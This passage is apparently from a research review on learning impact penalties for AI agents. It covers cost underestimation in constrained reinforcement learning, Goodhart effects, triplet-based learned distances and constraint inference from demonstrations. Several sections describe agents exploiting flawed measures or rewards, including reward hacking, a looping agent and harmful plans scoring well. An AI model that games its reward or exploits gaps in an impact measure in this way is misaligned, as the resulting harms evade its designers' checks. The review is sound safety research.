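The left side is what the agent maximises. The first bracket on the right is what it should maximise, and the second is the amount by which the learned measure underestimates impact. So the agent looks for plans that are good or whose impact the measure underestimates. Raising β strengthens the penalty but magnifies the measure's errors by the same factor.

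The closest results come from constrained reinforcement learning, in which an agent maximises reward while keeping its expected total cost under a fixed limit. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) shows that such agents tend to underestimate cost even when their errors average zero. Suppose two actions each have a true cost of 10, and each estimate is off by +1 or −1 with equal probability. The lower of the two estimates is 9 three times out of four and 11 otherwise, so it averages 9.5. An agent that updates its estimates using the action with the lowest estimated cost passes this underestimate back to its estimates for earlier steps.

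Gao and colleagues compared the costs estimated by two existing algorithms with the true costs, averaged over 1,000 episodes, and found that the algorithms consistently underestimated costs in several environments. Actions with high rewards and high costs looked safe, so the agents took them. The researchers then stored the unsafe states that the agent had visited and gave similar states an extra cost. This greatly reduced violations, and performance was comparable to that of other methods. These findings apply directly to impact, since it can serve as the cost. The bias arises even when the cost of each step is correct, so a perfectly learned d wouldn't remove it.

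*Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) addresses the same bias in agents that learn from recorded data. It trains several cost estimators and compares an upper estimate, rather than the average, with the cost budget. The paper accepts that this leaves fewer policies to choose from.

How bad the result gets depends more on the largest errors than on the average error. Goodhart's law holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the strength of this effect depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly the probability of an error falls as its size increases. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend the analysis to errors that depend on the true goal. They write the measured score as the true value plus an error, and study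 what happens to the true value among options that score above a threshold m as m rises.

If the true value and the error both follow bell curves, and the true value varies more, pushing up the score also pushes up the true value. With variances of 4 and 1 and no correlation, the expected true value is about 0.8m for a score threshold of m. Optimising harder instead lowers the expected true value in an example where the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that huge errors are more common than under a bell curve, and where large errors tend to occur when the true value is small. With one choice of settings, the expected true value is about 1/m², which is 0.01 at a threshold of 10 and 0.0025 at 20, so it approaches its minimum of zero as the threshold rises.

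These results hold for any score, so they also apply to a reward with an impact penalty. Errors in impact may well resemble the heavy-tailed example. A learned measure that never goes below zero can underrate a plan by at most that plan's true impact, so only catastrophic plans can be enormously underrated. It is unknown how often learned measures make such errors, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call for studies of how common heavy tails are in practice.

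The floor at zero also has an advantage, because it prevents the penalty from turning into a bonus. If doing nothing has zero reward and zero measured impact, a plan can beat it only if the plan's task reward is positive. Errors in d̂ may fail to deter the agent from harm, but unlike errors in the reward function, they can't make harm attractive when the task doesn't.

The effect of an error in the impact measure also depends on how strongly the system optimises. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) considers a system that multiplies the initial probability of each output by exp(score/λ), where a smaller λ means stronger optimisation. Suppose a harmful plan and a safe one are equally likely at first, and an underestimate of impact puts the harmful plan's score 0.15 above the safe one's. The harmful plan becomes 1.2 times as likely as the safe one at λ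 = 1, 4.5 times as likely at λ = 0.1, and over three million times as likely at λ = 0.01.

Shang and colleagues prove a related result for training. Scoring certain outputs wrongly makes little difference if the system hardly ever produces them at the start. But their bound requires this starting probability to shrink exponentially with the length of training. The result also doesn't cover a planner that searches through plans directly, since it can choose a plan however unlikely that plan was beforehand.

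Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information a designer has to give a very capable agent to make its objective safe. In their model the objective scores only outcomes, which can be sequences of observations like the histories that d compares. They prove that the designer has to supply at least K/p bits. p is the largest chance, averaged over possible environments, that the agent can bring about any one outcome. K measures how far a safe result is from what the agent would achieve by optimising an arbitrary objective. If optimising an arbitrary objective gives a value of about 0.01 and safety requires 0.5, K is about 2.3 bits. With p at one in a million, the designer has to supply at least 2.3 million bits, and an answer to a two-way comparison provides at most one bit. For a realistic coding agent they expect the requirement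 to be far larger, perhaps terabytes multiplied by millions or billions.

The theorem assumes that a learner can't infer the value of one outcome from the value of any other, so it couldn't generalise from one broken vase to the next. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which outcomes fall into groups of equal value. They argue that grouping outcomes may help little, because if similar outcomes are attainable in the same environments, a whole group is no easier to attain than a single member.

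This bound doesn't apply directly to impact, because it assumes that the designer fixes the objective independently of the environment. An impact penalty compares the outcome with a baseline that the agent predicts from its environment, so the objective changes with the environment. The designer doesn't have to describe an acceptable state of the office in advance, because the state the office would be in without the robot's interference already serves as one. In the paper's example, a coding agent that does nothing leaves an electricity grid as valuable as before. Having this baseline is a reason to expect that learning low impact takes less human data than learning a complete reward function, although a learned measure can still approve harmful plans.

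Marklund and colleagues also prove that an objective built from very little information can still do better than uninformed behaviour if the designer limits optimisation by the right amount. They call this Goldilocks' Law. The proof shows that a right amount exists, but a designer would still have to find it. The law should also apply to an impact penalty, because limiting optimisation keeps the agent from searching out the measure's worst errors.

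A firm guarantee requires stronger assumptions. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives algorithms that, with high probability, never execute an unsafe policy, provided the learner knows one policy that stays strictly within the cost limits. If the learner doesn't know that policy's costs, it runs the policy repeatedly and adds a safety margin to the average. Quadrupling the number of trials halves the margin. For a robot, staying in its dock might qualify as the safe policy. But the margin accounts for random variation in the costs, and it wouldn't help if the measure used to calculate them ignores vases.

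### When the goal is worth too much

To set β in the usual objective, task reward minus weighted impact, Naiff and Goel suggest starting with a value so high that the agent does nothing and lowering it until the agent completes the task. They add that this assumes the agent's behavior changes smoothly from safe and useless to harmful and effective as β falls, with a safe and effective range in between. In the example with 22 points for cleaning, the correct measure leaves a wide range, because the robot takes the slow route at any β above 4. If the measure wrongly gives the slow route an impact of 0.7, the robot stays in its dock while β is above 12 and takes the fast route and breaks the vase when β is just below 12, so no setting is both safe and effective. Naiff and Goel also worry that people may not notice when they have left the safe range, since the agent may foresee long-term effects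 that people don't.

A commenter in a forum discussion raised an objection that holds even if d is perfect. If the goal greatly overvalues some option, the AI will accept a large, correctly estimated impact penalty for a larger, wrongly estimated gain. Suppose the designer mistakenly sets the time penalty to 10 points per second instead of 1. The fast route now saves 40 points, so at β = 10 the robot breaks the vase, even though its estimate of the impact is exactly right. The commenter argued more generally that splitting a problem in two simplifies it only if the parts don't depend on each other. Here, the designer still has to get the reward right even if the AI learns to measure impact.

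Armstrong and Levinstein's 2015 answer was to put an upper bound on the task reward and none on the penalty. If the reward lies between 0 and 1 and β is 10, any plan with an impact above 0.1 scores less than zero, so doing nothing is better. Overvaluing the goal can't raise this limit, because the reward never exceeds 1. They add that the agent should be able to get close to the maximum reward without much difficulty. This works well against errors in the reward, but it limits only the impact the agent measures. If the agent uses expected impact, a one in 100,000 chance of an impact of 5,000 counts as 0.05, which is within the limit.

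A designer can also replace the trade-off with a fixed limit on impact, as in the constrained agents that Gao and colleagues studied. The agent then can't exceed the limit however inflated the reward is, but it also can't exceed it when the task is worth the extra impact. Among the permitted plans, the agent still picks the one with the highest reward. If an inflated reward overvalues harmful plans, they move towards the top of the ranking, where missing a single harm is enough for the agent to pick a harmful plan.

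Another possibility is to correct the goal. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, argue that most known cases of agents exploiting a reward function come from some rewards being too high, and that correcting a few of these may be enough. Their method trains an agent on the designer's reward function and collects comparisons between its behaviour and that of a reference policy. When the comparisons contradict the reward function, the method tends to lower the score of the worse behaviour instead of raising the score of the better one. On a set of benchmarks it needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward function from scratch, although a Bradley–Terry model gave the answers instead of people. Overvalued goals may therefore take fairly little data to repair, but the repair is itself reward learning,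 so its data should be counted in the total that a low-impact agent needs.

With a bounded reward or a fixed limit, then, the designer doesn't need an exactly right goal, but has to rely more on the measure. The commenter still saw some promise in the approach. A researcher could ask people how different two scenarios are, instead of which is better, and use the answers to train a system's description of the world rather than its goals.

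## Learning a distance between behaviours from similarity judgements

People use rating scales differently, so when they score how different two scenarios are, one rater's 7 out of 10 may be another's 4. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025), which compares how people and language models judge the similarity of words, gives this mismatch as the reason researchers turned to triplet questions. In a triplet question, a rater sees three items and says only which of them are more alike.

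In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked people triplet questions about a robot's movements. They wanted the robot to learn which features of its behaviour matter to people, so that it could then learn each person's reward function from fewer answers. They weren't trying to measure impact. In one of their examples, a robot brings its owner coffee. On some days the owner wants a favourite mug carried close to the table, in case it slips. On other days the owner wants the mug kept well clear of the table, because steam from a hot meal makes it hard for the robot to see. Height matters every day, even though the preferred height changes. The method finds such features by learning a distance between behaviours, so the experiment is closely related to Naiff and Goel's d.

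### From answers to a distance

The person sees three trajectories and picks the two most alike. A neural network φ turns each trajectory ξ into a short list of numbers, called its embedding, and the distance between two trajectories is

d(ξ₁, ξ₂) = ‖φ(ξ₁) − φ(ξ₂)‖²

In words, subtract one list from the other, square each difference and add up the squares. At first the distances mean nothing. Training adjusts φ to reduce a quantity called the triplet loss:

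L(A, P, N) = max( d(A, P) − d(A, N) + α, 0 )

Here A is a reference trajectory, P is the one the person found similar to it, N is the odd one out, and α is a margin that the researchers choose. The loss is zero when N is at least α further from A than P is. The person picks a similar pair without saying which member is the reference, so the method computes the loss once with each member as A and adds the two results.

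Suppose φ gives a single number per trajectory and α is 1. A person says that two routes round the vase are alike and the route through it is the odd one out. Suppose φ puts the two detours at 0 and 1 and the route through the vase at 1.2. The squared distance is then 1 between the detours, 1.44 from the first detour to the odd one out, and 0.04 from the second. The losses for the two detours are 0.56 and 1.96, for a total of 2.52. If training moves the route through the vase to 3, its squared distances from the detours become 9 and 4, and both losses fall to zero.

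Bobu and colleagues trained φ for 3,000 passes through the similarity answers. They then froze φ and trained a second network to turn an embedding into a reward, using one person's choices between pairs of trajectories. The similarity answers can therefore be reused for everyone who uses the robot, and only the second network needs data from each new person.

### Simulated judges

The first experiments used simulated people in two environments. In the simpler one, a robot crosses a five-by-five grid between opposite corners, past two obstacles and a laptop. The four features that matter are its distances from the three objects and the angle at which it holds its load. In the harder one, a robot arm with seven joints moves over a table near a laptop and a person. The features are its height above the table, whether it holds the load upright, and its distances from the laptop and the person.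 The network receives only raw positions and angles, 19 numbers per trajectory in the grid and 2,037 for the arm.

A simulated person answered each triplet question by computing the four features and picking the two trajectories that were closest in them. The researchers compared the resulting embedding with several others:

- a self-supervised one, from a network that learned to compress trajectories and rebuild them, with no human data;
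- a multi-task one, from a network that learned the reward functions of 10 or 50 simulated people at once;
- one from the preferences of a single imaginary person who weighs all features equally;
- a random one, from a network with no training.

The embeddings learned from preferences were trained on as many answers as SIRL, between 100 and 1,000. This is nearly the test needed to answer Naiff and Goel's question, with the number of labels fixed and only the type of question asked varied.

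The researchers scored each embedding by how well a linear formula could recover the four true features from it, and by how well a reward function built on it predicted new preferences. In the grid, SIRL beat every alternative on both scores. For the arm, 100 similarity answers were too few, and SIRL without pre-training predicted preferences no better than chance. With 1,000 answers, it again beat every alternative. The random embedding often did better than those trained on preferences. Bobu and colleagues suggest that preference training picks up features that merely correlate with the choices in the training data, and that a wrong bias does more harm than having no bias.

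The result favours asking about similarity, but the simulation assumes much of what is in dispute. The simulated person judged similarity by exactly the four features the researchers later tested for, never made a mistake, and had no preferences that could affect the answers. Each similarity answer drew on all four features, whereas a preference answer reveals little about a feature the person hardly cares about in that task.

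### Ten people and a robot arm

The study with real people used the arm and only two features, height above the table and distance from the laptop. Ten people aged 20 to 28, most with a technical background, each answered 100 similarity questions. The researchers then gave each person a scenario, such as smoke in the kitchen that requires the arm to stay high, and asked for 100 preferences that fitted it. They compared SIRL only with the random embedding.

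The SIRL embedding was about twice as predictive of the two true features as the random embedding (p < .0001). It also predicted preferences better, but by a smaller margin. The table gives the statistical tests for the preference result. Its last column, which can be calculated from F, is the share of the variation in accuracy that the choice of embedding accounts for.

| Who gave the preference answers | F(1, 18) | p | Share of variation |
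|---|---|---|---|
| The ten participants | 6.02 | .025 | 25% |
| Each participant in turn, with their own similarity answers left out of the training | 4.75 | .043 | 21% |
| Simulated people | 16.11 | < .001 | 47% |

The second row is encouraging for reusing labels, because an embedding worked about as well for a person who had contributed no labels to it.

Bobu and colleagues say the effect was much smaller than in simulation. A shortage of data probably doesn't explain this, because the ten people gave 1,000 similarity answers in total, as many as in the largest simulated runs, and the network had to find two features instead of four. The researchers partly attribute the smaller effect to the interface, which showed three-dimensional movements on a flat screen, so some people judged the same trajectories differently from different angles. Noise in the preference answers also contributed,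 since accuracy improved slightly for both embeddings when simulated people gave those answers.

Some participants also found it hard to weigh one feature against the other. Say trajectories A and B both stay low over the table, while B and C both pass close to the laptop. Whether B is more like A or C depends on how much height matters compared with distance from the laptop, and a person who worries about spilt coffee will probably give the laptop more weight. Bobu and colleagues therefore doubt that similarity answers are entirely free of preference. They also admit that they had almost "engineered" the participants' idea of what matters by describing the two features and some possible preferences before the first question. No one has yet tested whether people who know their own robot would answer without regard to their preferences.

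Larger and more recent data strengthen the doubt. Garcia and Isik (2025), in *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception*, collected 49,484 odd-one-out judgements from 245 people, who watched three-second clips of two people interacting and were told to focus on what the people in the clips were doing. Video networks trained on these judgements also represented how pleasant or unpleasant an interaction was, although nobody had trained them on that. The learned distance therefore carries information about value, perhaps because viewers sorted the clips partly by pleasantness, or perhaps because hugs look more like other hugs than like fights.

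The same study shows how noisy such answers can be. Training raised one network's agreement with the human judgements, measured as a squared rank correlation, from 0.058 to 0.165. That is close to the ceiling of 0.213, which Garcia and Isik estimated by comparing two halves of the human data. So even a perfect model of these judgements would leave most of the variation unexplained. This may be partly because the data were sparse, as the test judgements covered only 637 of the 1,225 possible pairs of clips.

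In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025) let 25 people browse thousands of videos, sounds and head movements for a robot that finds lost items, without telling them what to prefer. Their method treats the behaviours a person tried as similar to one another and different from the ones the person ignored, then uses the same triplet loss. Trying a behaviour took 9 seconds on average, compared with 27 for answering an explicit question. In a test with 42 new people, features learned this way, alone or combined with self-supervised ones, gave the best estimates of preferences in 13 of 15 comparisons. The method is a quick way to collect data for reward learning, but it suits impact badly because it counts two behaviours as similar when the same person found both interesting, so the data reflect preferences from the start.

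### What an impact measure still needs

SIRL's d measures the distance between any two trajectories, so a designer can score impact by making one of them the baseline. This partly solves the earlier problem with constants, because the distance from a trajectory to itself is always zero.

But the raters have to see the baseline too, and the form of the question matters. Suppose raters see the baseline and two routes that each break a vase, and are asked which two clips are most alike. They will probably pair the two routes, which doesn't show which route departs further from the baseline. In *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) instead fix one item as the reference and ask which of the other two is more like it. With the baseline as the reference, every answer ranks the other two clips by impact.

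For an impact measure, raters would also have to be asked what the robot changed rather than how it moved, and the clips would have to show the room afterwards. In SIRL's experiments nothing breaks, and the features describe where the arm goes and how it holds its load. An arm that passes high over an empty table and one that passes low can be far apart in d even if they leave the room in the same condition.

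Swapping the two trajectories leaves d unchanged, so the measure doesn't distinguish damage from repair. Breaking a vase that would otherwise have stayed whole gives the same distance as mending one that would otherwise have stayed broken, so a limit that prevents the first also prevents the second. Naiff and Goel accept this drawback, but their definition doesn't require symmetry. Relative reachability, for instance, counts only losses. For a learned distance to do the same, someone has to label which changes are losses, which is much closer to judging which outcome is better.

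### Why the answers can't fix a tolerance

The designer still has to decide how much distance is too much. Take three outcomes in the office: the baseline, the slow route and the fast route that breaks the vase. Suppose these are the distances between them.

| Pair | d | d squared |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline and slow route | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Slow route and fast route | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Baseline and fast route | 0.7 | 0.49 |

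Both columns put the pairs in the same order. Squaring preserves the order of non-negative numbers, so a person who judges by d and one who judges by d² will give identical answers to every triplet question. But a tolerance of 0.5 rules out the fast route under d (0.7) and allows it under d² (0.49).

The loss function doesn't determine a unique distance. Researchers choose its margin α, which sets a minimum gap, and many different embeddings bring the loss to zero. Papers also differ in the distance they use. Mattson and Brown (2023), in *Leveraging Human Feedback to Evolve and Discover Novel Emergent Behaviors*, use a triplet loss with unsquared distances for the behaviour of robot swarms. *Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) learns a description of behaviour from human answers and lets the user combine it with any distance measure. This freedom does little harm in SIRL, where a second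 network learns how to turn the embedding into a reward, but it matters more for a tolerance, which applies directly to the distance.

Paired preferences have a similar gap. Skalse and colleagues prove that if people compare trajectories without mistakes, their answers reveal only the order of the total rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten changes no answer. In some environments, the answers also stay the same under any other change to single-step rewards that preserves their order and keeps zero at zero. Knowing the order is often enough for a reward learner, because an agent choosing among outcomes known with certainty needs to know only which is best, but an impact-limited agent also needs to know how much impact is too much.

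The designer can supply that point with an example instead of a number. If the learned measure correctly ranks 1,000 outcomes by their distance from the baseline, the designer can show a rater the middle one, ask whether that much change is acceptable, and move up or down the ranking depending on the answer. Ten yes-or-no answers are enough to find the boundary. Squaring all the distances wouldn't move it, because their order would stay the same, so a hard limit in one setting needs little more than the order. However, the ten answers are judgements of value, because they are about what people will tolerate. The designer also can't assume that the same boundary holds in another building with another baseline, because no single triplet compares departures from two different baselines.

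When outcomes are uncertain, the sizes of the distances matter again. Suppose a broken vase is at distance 1 from the baseline and a burnt-down office is at distance 10. A plan with a one in 20 chance of fire then has an expected impact of 0.5, half that of a plan certain to break the vase. If the distances are squared, the risky plan has an expected impact of 5, five times that of breaking the vase. Triplet answers about outcomes can't show which scale is right, because squaring keeps the distances in the same order. Skalse and colleagues point out that knowing only the order of rewards is also not enough for an agent facing uncertain outcomes. The weighted penalty depends on the sizes of the distances even without risk, because β multiplies the distance itself.

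Mistakes can supply some of the missing information. If people err more often when two options are close, their error rates show how close the options are. This is how the Bradley–Terry model recovers differences in reward, whereas flawless answers give only an order. But Skalse and colleagues stress that this inference depends heavily on the exact form of the errors. An analyst who assumed that errors depend on gaps in d would infer different magnitudes from the same answers than one who assumed they depend on gaps in d². Response times may also help. Bobu and colleagues noticed that people took longer over some triplets than others, and suggest using response time to judge how far to trust an answer.

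### Searching with a learned distance

A distance that predicts people's answers well can still fail when a program searches with it. Ding and colleagues tested this with a program that searches for many good, varied solutions, using a learned distance to measure how much they differ. In one task the solutions were positions of a robot arm, and a formula based on the arm's true position replaced the human judge. The program scored 54.5 out of 100 when it learned the distance once from randomly generated solutions, 72.5 when it kept collecting new answers about the solutions it had found, and 74.8 when it used the true distance.

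Those scores count everything the program found during the search. A stricter test scores only the final collection. The program organises that collection by the learned distance, so the score reflects how well that distance matches the true one. The corresponding figures were 31.8, 56.4 and 74.8. In a second task, navigating a maze, new answers didn't help on the stricter test. The score was 23.7 without them and 22.5 with them, compared with 42.7 for the true distance. So collecting answers during the search can help a lot, but it doesn't guarantee an accurate distance.

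Sorting behaviours into classes can produce many similarity judgements from few labels. Mattson and Brown had a person sort pictures of swarm behaviour into classes, then generated triplets, each with two behaviours from one class and an odd one out from another. If someone sorts 100 behaviours into five classes of 20, there are 950 pairs within classes and 80 possible odd ones out for each pair, which makes 76,000 triplets from 100 labels. On a previously unstudied kind of swarm, their approach found 19% more kinds of behaviour than the earlier method, which relied on features handwritten by experts.

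These programs reward distance between behaviours, whereas an impact penalty punishes distance from the baseline. A search for variety tends to select behaviours that the measure wrongly places far apart, which wastes effort, while a planner that must stay close to the baseline tends to select harmful plans that the measure wrongly places near it. SIRL's training encourages φ to discard whatever doesn't affect people's similarity answers, and in the simulations φ compresses each trajectory to six numbers. If none of the clips shows a broken vase, nothing in the training encourages φ to record whether the vase is whole, so φ may place a trajectory that breaks it very close to one that doesn't.

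## Inferring what to leave alone from human behaviour

People who work in an office cross it every day without breaking the vase, and a learner can use this as evidence that the vase should be left alone, without asking them anything. Like SIRL's clips, their behaviour includes no examples of the vase breaking. But a learner that knows where someone was going can infer that they avoided a shorter route that would have broken it.

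Such evidence may be reusable across many tasks. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues proposed learning an impact penalty from many tasks at once, because side effects may be more alike across tasks than goals are. A factory robot, like the painting and cleaning robots mentioned earlier, should probably avoid knocking over furniture. They suggested storing what a system learns about side effects in separate parameters from what it learns about its task, so that designers can replace one and keep the other.

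Sharing what robots learn about side effects reduces the number of demonstrations more when side effects make up more of the learning. Suppose it takes 900 demonstrations to learn about side effects in an office and 100 to learn each goal. Ten robots that each learn everything need 10,000 demonstrations, while ten that share what they know about side effects need 1,900. If side effects took 100 demonstrations and each goal took 900, sharing would only reduce the total from 10,000 to 9,100.

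### Constraints that explain a detour

Most work on this idea learns constraints, which forbid some states or actions outright, instead of a graded measure of impact. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the learner already knows the reward the person was pursuing, such as getting across the room quickly, and has to find out what else held the person back. Their model of the person resembles the Bradley–Terry model. The probability of a route ξ under a set of constraints C is

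P(ξ | C) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z(C)

where R(ξ) is the route's total reward and Z(C) is the sum of exp(R) over all the routes that C allows. Forbidden routes have zero probability. A new constraint removes routes from Z(C), which makes every remaining route more probable. The best constraint is therefore the one that removes the most probability without ruling out anything a person did.

In the office, the fast route through the vase has a reward of −10 and the slow one −14. Without constraints, the model predicts that a person takes the slow route with probability 1 / (1 + e⁴), or 1.8%. If the vase's position is off limits, that probability is 100%, because only the slow route is left. Seeing one detour therefore multiplies the odds that the constraint exists by about 56. Without the constraint, three detours in a row would have a probability of about six in a million.

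Without limits, this rule would forbid every state and action that doesn't appear in the demonstrations, which is useless. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by considering one state, action or feature at a time. Their algorithm adds whichever constraint removes the most probability, and stops when the next one would improve the match between predicted and observed routes by less than a threshold. They prove that this step-by-step search removes at least 75% as much probability as the best pair of constraints, and at least 63% as much as the best set of any size.

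They first tested the algorithm on a nine-by-nine grid, using 100 simulated walks from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right. It recovered constraints of all three kinds but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. Walkers heading for the bottom-right corner would be unlikely to make that move even if it were allowed, so its absence from the walks did not reveal the ban.

The second test used recordings of 16 volunteers walking round an obstacle on the floor. Scobee and Sastry estimated the volunteers' reward from walks across the same space without the obstacle, then divided the floor into one-foot squares and looked for constraints. The algorithm found the obstacle, along with three squares that weren't part of it. Recording people with and without an object is a good way to learn what they were trying to do. But people walk round an obstacle partly for their own comfort,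 so the test doesn't show that the method can detect concern for an object such as a vase.

### Forbidden or merely not useful

The missed diagonal move is an example of a general problem that is easier to see on a smaller grid. Suppose the office has nine squares, with columns A to C and rows 1 to 3. The vase stands in the middle square, B2, and each step subtracts one point. The learner observes a person making three walks.

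| Walk | Cheapest path | Path the person took | Squares nobody has entered so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 to C1 | Along row 1, 2 steps | The same | A2, B2, C2, A3, B3, C3 |
| A2 to C2 | Through B2, 2 steps | Down and along row 1, 4 steps | B2, A3, B3, C3 |
| A3 to C3 | Along row 3, 2 steps | The same | B2 |

A learner can't infer anything about the vase from the walk along row 1, because B2 isn't on the way. If it forbids every unvisited square, it will forbid six squares after this walk, five of them wrongly.

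On the walk from A2 to C2, the person takes two extra steps to avoid B2, which makes sense if B2 is forbidden. A detour through row 3 would have been just as short, and one walk can't show whether row 3 is forbidden too or the person just happened to choose the other side. Scobee and Sastry's formula favours forbidding it. If the straight path and the two detours are the only options, the walk has a probability of 11% with no constraints, 50% if B2 is forbidden, and 100% if B3 is forbidden as well. But the walk along row 3 goes through B3, so B3 can't be forbidden, which leaves the vase's square, B2, as the only forbidden one.

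More walks on the same task can also help. If four people walk from A2 to C2 and two go round each side, forbidding B2 alone predicts that split exactly, so the algorithm adds no more constraints. Scobee and Sastry found that false constraints became rarer with more demonstrations. But even a thousand walks from A1 to C1 would provide almost no evidence about B2.

### New robots and new tasks

Checking every state and action is impractical for a robot with many joints. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021) therefore trained a neural network to output a number near 1 for a permitted state and action and near 0 for a forbidden one. Training alternates between an agent learning to earn as much of the known reward as it can within the current constraint, and the network being updated to permit what the expert did and forbid what the agent did differently.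 An additional term in the training objective favours forbidding as little as possible.

This loop partly addresses the earlier worry that a planner will pick the most valuable plan that a learned measure fails to block. Each round searches for such plans and corrects the network where it failed to block them. However, the search covers only plans that are valuable for the training task, and a different task could make other plans valuable.

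In one experiment, an agent earned three points each time it drove onto a golden tile on a rectangular track. Without a constraint, it moved back and forth on one tile instead of going round the track. With a constraint learned from an expert, it performed as well as the expert. In another experiment, a simulated four-legged robot called Ant earned reward for moving away from its starting point, and moving backwards was easier than moving forwards. The experts never went more than three units backwards, and the method also learned to keep the robot within that limit. An imitation-learning method did equally well on both tasks.

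Anwar and colleagues then transferred the constraints learned from Ant to two new robots: a simple point that earned reward for circling the origin at a distance of ten units, and Ant with two legs disabled. Only the robots with Anwar and colleagues' constraint reached expert performance. Robots with the imitation method's constraint never crossed the boundary, but they earned less than robots with no constraint at all, apparently because that constraint was too restrictive. Two constraints can therefore look equally good on the task that produced the demonstrations but give very different results on another task.

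The point robot has no legs, so Anwar and colleagues also had to retrain the network on position alone before transferring the constraint to that robot. They could do this because they knew the constraint was about position. For a vase, somebody would similarly have to know which parts of the robot's description are relevant to the vase and which are only about the robot's joints.

*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy et al., 2023) comes closest to testing the 2016 argument. Its example is a kitchen robot that shouldn't break plates, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. The learner receives demonstrations of several tasks, each with its own known reward, and looks for a single constraint that fits all of them. In each round, it trains one agent per task within the current constraint, then changes the constraint to penalise whatever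 the agents do more than the experts across all the tasks combined. If the expert on one task never enters an area but the expert on another does, the second expert's behaviour is evidence against forbidding it.

Kim and colleagues tested this in a simulated maze where the agent could pass through walls, losing one point per step. The experts completed ten tasks with different goals in the same maze and went round the walls. A network trained on one task learned nonexistent walls that would have stopped the agent from completing more than half of the tasks. Training ten networks separately and taking the average or maximum of their outputs didn't work either. The maximum keeps every nonexistent wall, and the average presumably weakens the real walls that only a few tasks give any reason to cross. A single network trained on all ten tasks approximately recovered the maze, and its agents matched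 the experts' performance and safety.

This is good evidence that variety in tasks can matter more than the number of demonstrations per task. But the experts were programs trained on the true constraint, and every task took place in the same maze, with the same walls. In an office, a cleaner may move a chair that a painter should leave alone. Kim and colleagues assume that the constraint is the same for all tasks, so their results can't show how often people's restraint carries over from one job to another.

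### How many tasks are enough

Kim and colleagues also give a demanding sufficient condition for the demonstrations to identify the constraint uniquely, up to its scale. The learner needs as many distinct experts as there are combinations of state and action, every expert must be optimal, and the constraint must restrict what each of them does. On a ten-by-ten grid with four possible moves, meeting this condition takes 400 experts with different tasks.

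They consider full identification of the constraint unnecessary in practice, because a mistake about one corner of the office has no effect if no task ever makes that corner worth visiting. They therefore assume that tasks come at random from a fixed distribution, and ask how well the constraint will work on average for new tasks from that distribution.

Their proof includes a bound on how often a learned constraint forbids what an expert would do. Suppose the learner chooses among 1,000 candidate constraints and keeps only those that permit every demonstration. The bound requires about 530 tasks to be 95% sure that these constraints also permit the expert's behaviour in at least 90% of new tasks. With a million candidates, it requires about 875. Such bounds are usually pessimistic, and ten tasks were enough in the maze, but the required number of tasks grows slowly with the number of candidates,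 which is encouraging for a learner that has to consider many constraints. A second bound limits how much worse the agents' violations can be than the experts', again on average over tasks.

An average over tasks gives little assurance if the rare tasks are the dangerous ones. A robot that usually cleans floors might one day have to clear a blocked fire exit, which makes moving heavy furniture useful for the first time. The demonstrations may not include anyone who had a reason to move that furniture but chose not to.

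### Why the task reward has to be known

A learner can recognise a detour only if it knows what the direct route was worth to the person. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) explains that many combinations of rewards and constraints can produce the same demonstrations. Most methods therefore assume the reward is known and infer only the constraints.

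In the nine-square office, the walks that identified the forbidden square under a known reward no longer identify it when the reward is unknown. Suppose row 1 runs along a window, and the learner considers that the person might enjoy the view and gain one point for each row 1 square visited, counted once per walk. The walk from A2 to C2 through row 1 then scores 3 − 4 = −1, which beats −2 for the straight path through the vase. On the walk from A3 to C3, a detour to the window would score 3 − 6 = −3, so the person stays in row 3 and scores −2. Enjoyment of the view would therefore explain all three walks without any concern for the vase.

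A designer would forbid B2 only if they accepted the vase explanation. If they accepted the window explanation, the robot would go straight through the vase, because the view doesn't affect its choice of route. More walks could distinguish the two explanations, for example if someone avoided B2 by going through row 3, but the learner would then need data about the person's tastes as well as about the vase.

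Anwar and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume the reward is known for many tasks. They say most reward functions have the form "do this task while not doing these other things", and that the task part is often easy to write down. This matches Naiff and Goel's proposal, in which the designer supplies r and the system learns d.

Constraint inference requires knowing what the person in the demonstration wanted, which may not be what the designer wants from the robot. An employee who takes a longer route may want to pass the coffee machine or avoid a talkative colleague. A learner that assumes people only want to save time would wrongly infer that something on the direct route is forbidden. Such mistakes mostly make the robot too cautious. The error is more serious if the person values speed less than the learner assumes, or has a private reason to take a harmful shortcut, because the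 learner then misjudges what the person was giving up.

In *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, Jang, Song and Park (2023) replace the known reward with a weaker assumption: they choose only which features the task reward may depend on. Their method infers one overall reward from demonstrations and splits it into a task part, which explains as much of the behaviour as possible using those features, and a remainder, which it treats as the constraint. In one test, a robot carries an object on a tray without tilting the tray by more than 15 degrees. The task part could depend only on the positions of the tray and the goal, so any penalty for tilting had to end up in the remainder. Across their simulated tests, task success in new situations was up to 72% higher than with the next best method.

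This result depends heavily on the choice of features. If the researchers had allowed the task part to depend on tilt, the method could have assigned the concern about tilting to that part, and the concern would then have been lost when the task changed. For the office robot, somebody would have to decide in advance that the vase is not part of the task. That is much less than specifying the reward, but a person still has to supply the distinction between a goal and a side effect.

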